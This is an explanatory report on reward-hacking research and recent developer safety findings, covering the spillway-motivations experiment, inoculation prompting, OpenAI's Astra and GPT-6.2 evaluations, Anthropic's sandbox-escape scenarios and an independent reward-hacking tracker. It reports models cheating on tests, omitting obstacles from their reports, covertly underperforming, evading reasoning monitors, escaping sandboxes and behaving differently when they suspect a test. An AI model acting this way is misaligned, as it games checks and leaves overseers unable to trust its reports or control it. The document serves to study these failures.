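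Inoculation prompting tells a model during reinforcement learning that it may cheat, whereas the spillway method starts by training a motive into the model beforehand. Redwood Research suggests that a model may learn to ignore an instruction that always permits cheating, and hopes that the motive will be more durable. The two methods can be combined.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about an assistant with this motive, then on 200 examples in which the assistant wanted a higher score and cheated to get it. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems that each had one wrong test. The table shows how often the model cheated on new problems after training.

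| Method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, without them | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact cheat | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts had no extra training beforehand. The 200 examples also used the same kind of cheat as the later problems, and developers can't always predict what kind that will be. Readers of *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* objected that the model might have learned to cheat under one set of instructions and not under another, without acquiring the intended motive. One result that fits this objection is that, when told its desire for score was unsatisfied, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned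 full marks.

In principle, the method works with any number of reward terms, because the developers guarantee the total reward. Letting an agent read the scorer during training could make cheating more common, but the spillway is meant to absorb the extra cheating. After deployment, an agent that can read the scorer can also check the guarantee, so the developers need to make it true.

### What developers reported in late 2026

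After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the company's changes, including isolation and network controls, more monitoring, and stronger alignment training. These measures address the environment and the model's training as well as individual scores.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools. It considers the model's own alignment to be the main protection and monitoring to be an additional layer.

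*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether OpenAI could have corrected Sol's reward hacking so quickly, since it released Sol and Astra less than two months apart and may have trained them in similar ways. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show how Astra behaves. A more direct concern is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI acknowledges. Transformer quotes the company's admission that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

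The next version didn't reverse this. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles from their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more awareness of being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Anthropic reported a sharper improvement. It tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment). Most of the tasks required the models to escape it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

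Independent tests also found low rates of reward hacking for some of the newest models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that covers this behavior. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some developers have evidently become much better than others at preventing the kinds of cheating these scenarios measure.

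Lower rates are harder to interpret when models suspect a test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any of its other recent models, and said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model cheats 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, it will cheat in 2.9 percent of tests and 18.1 percent of real tasks. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.
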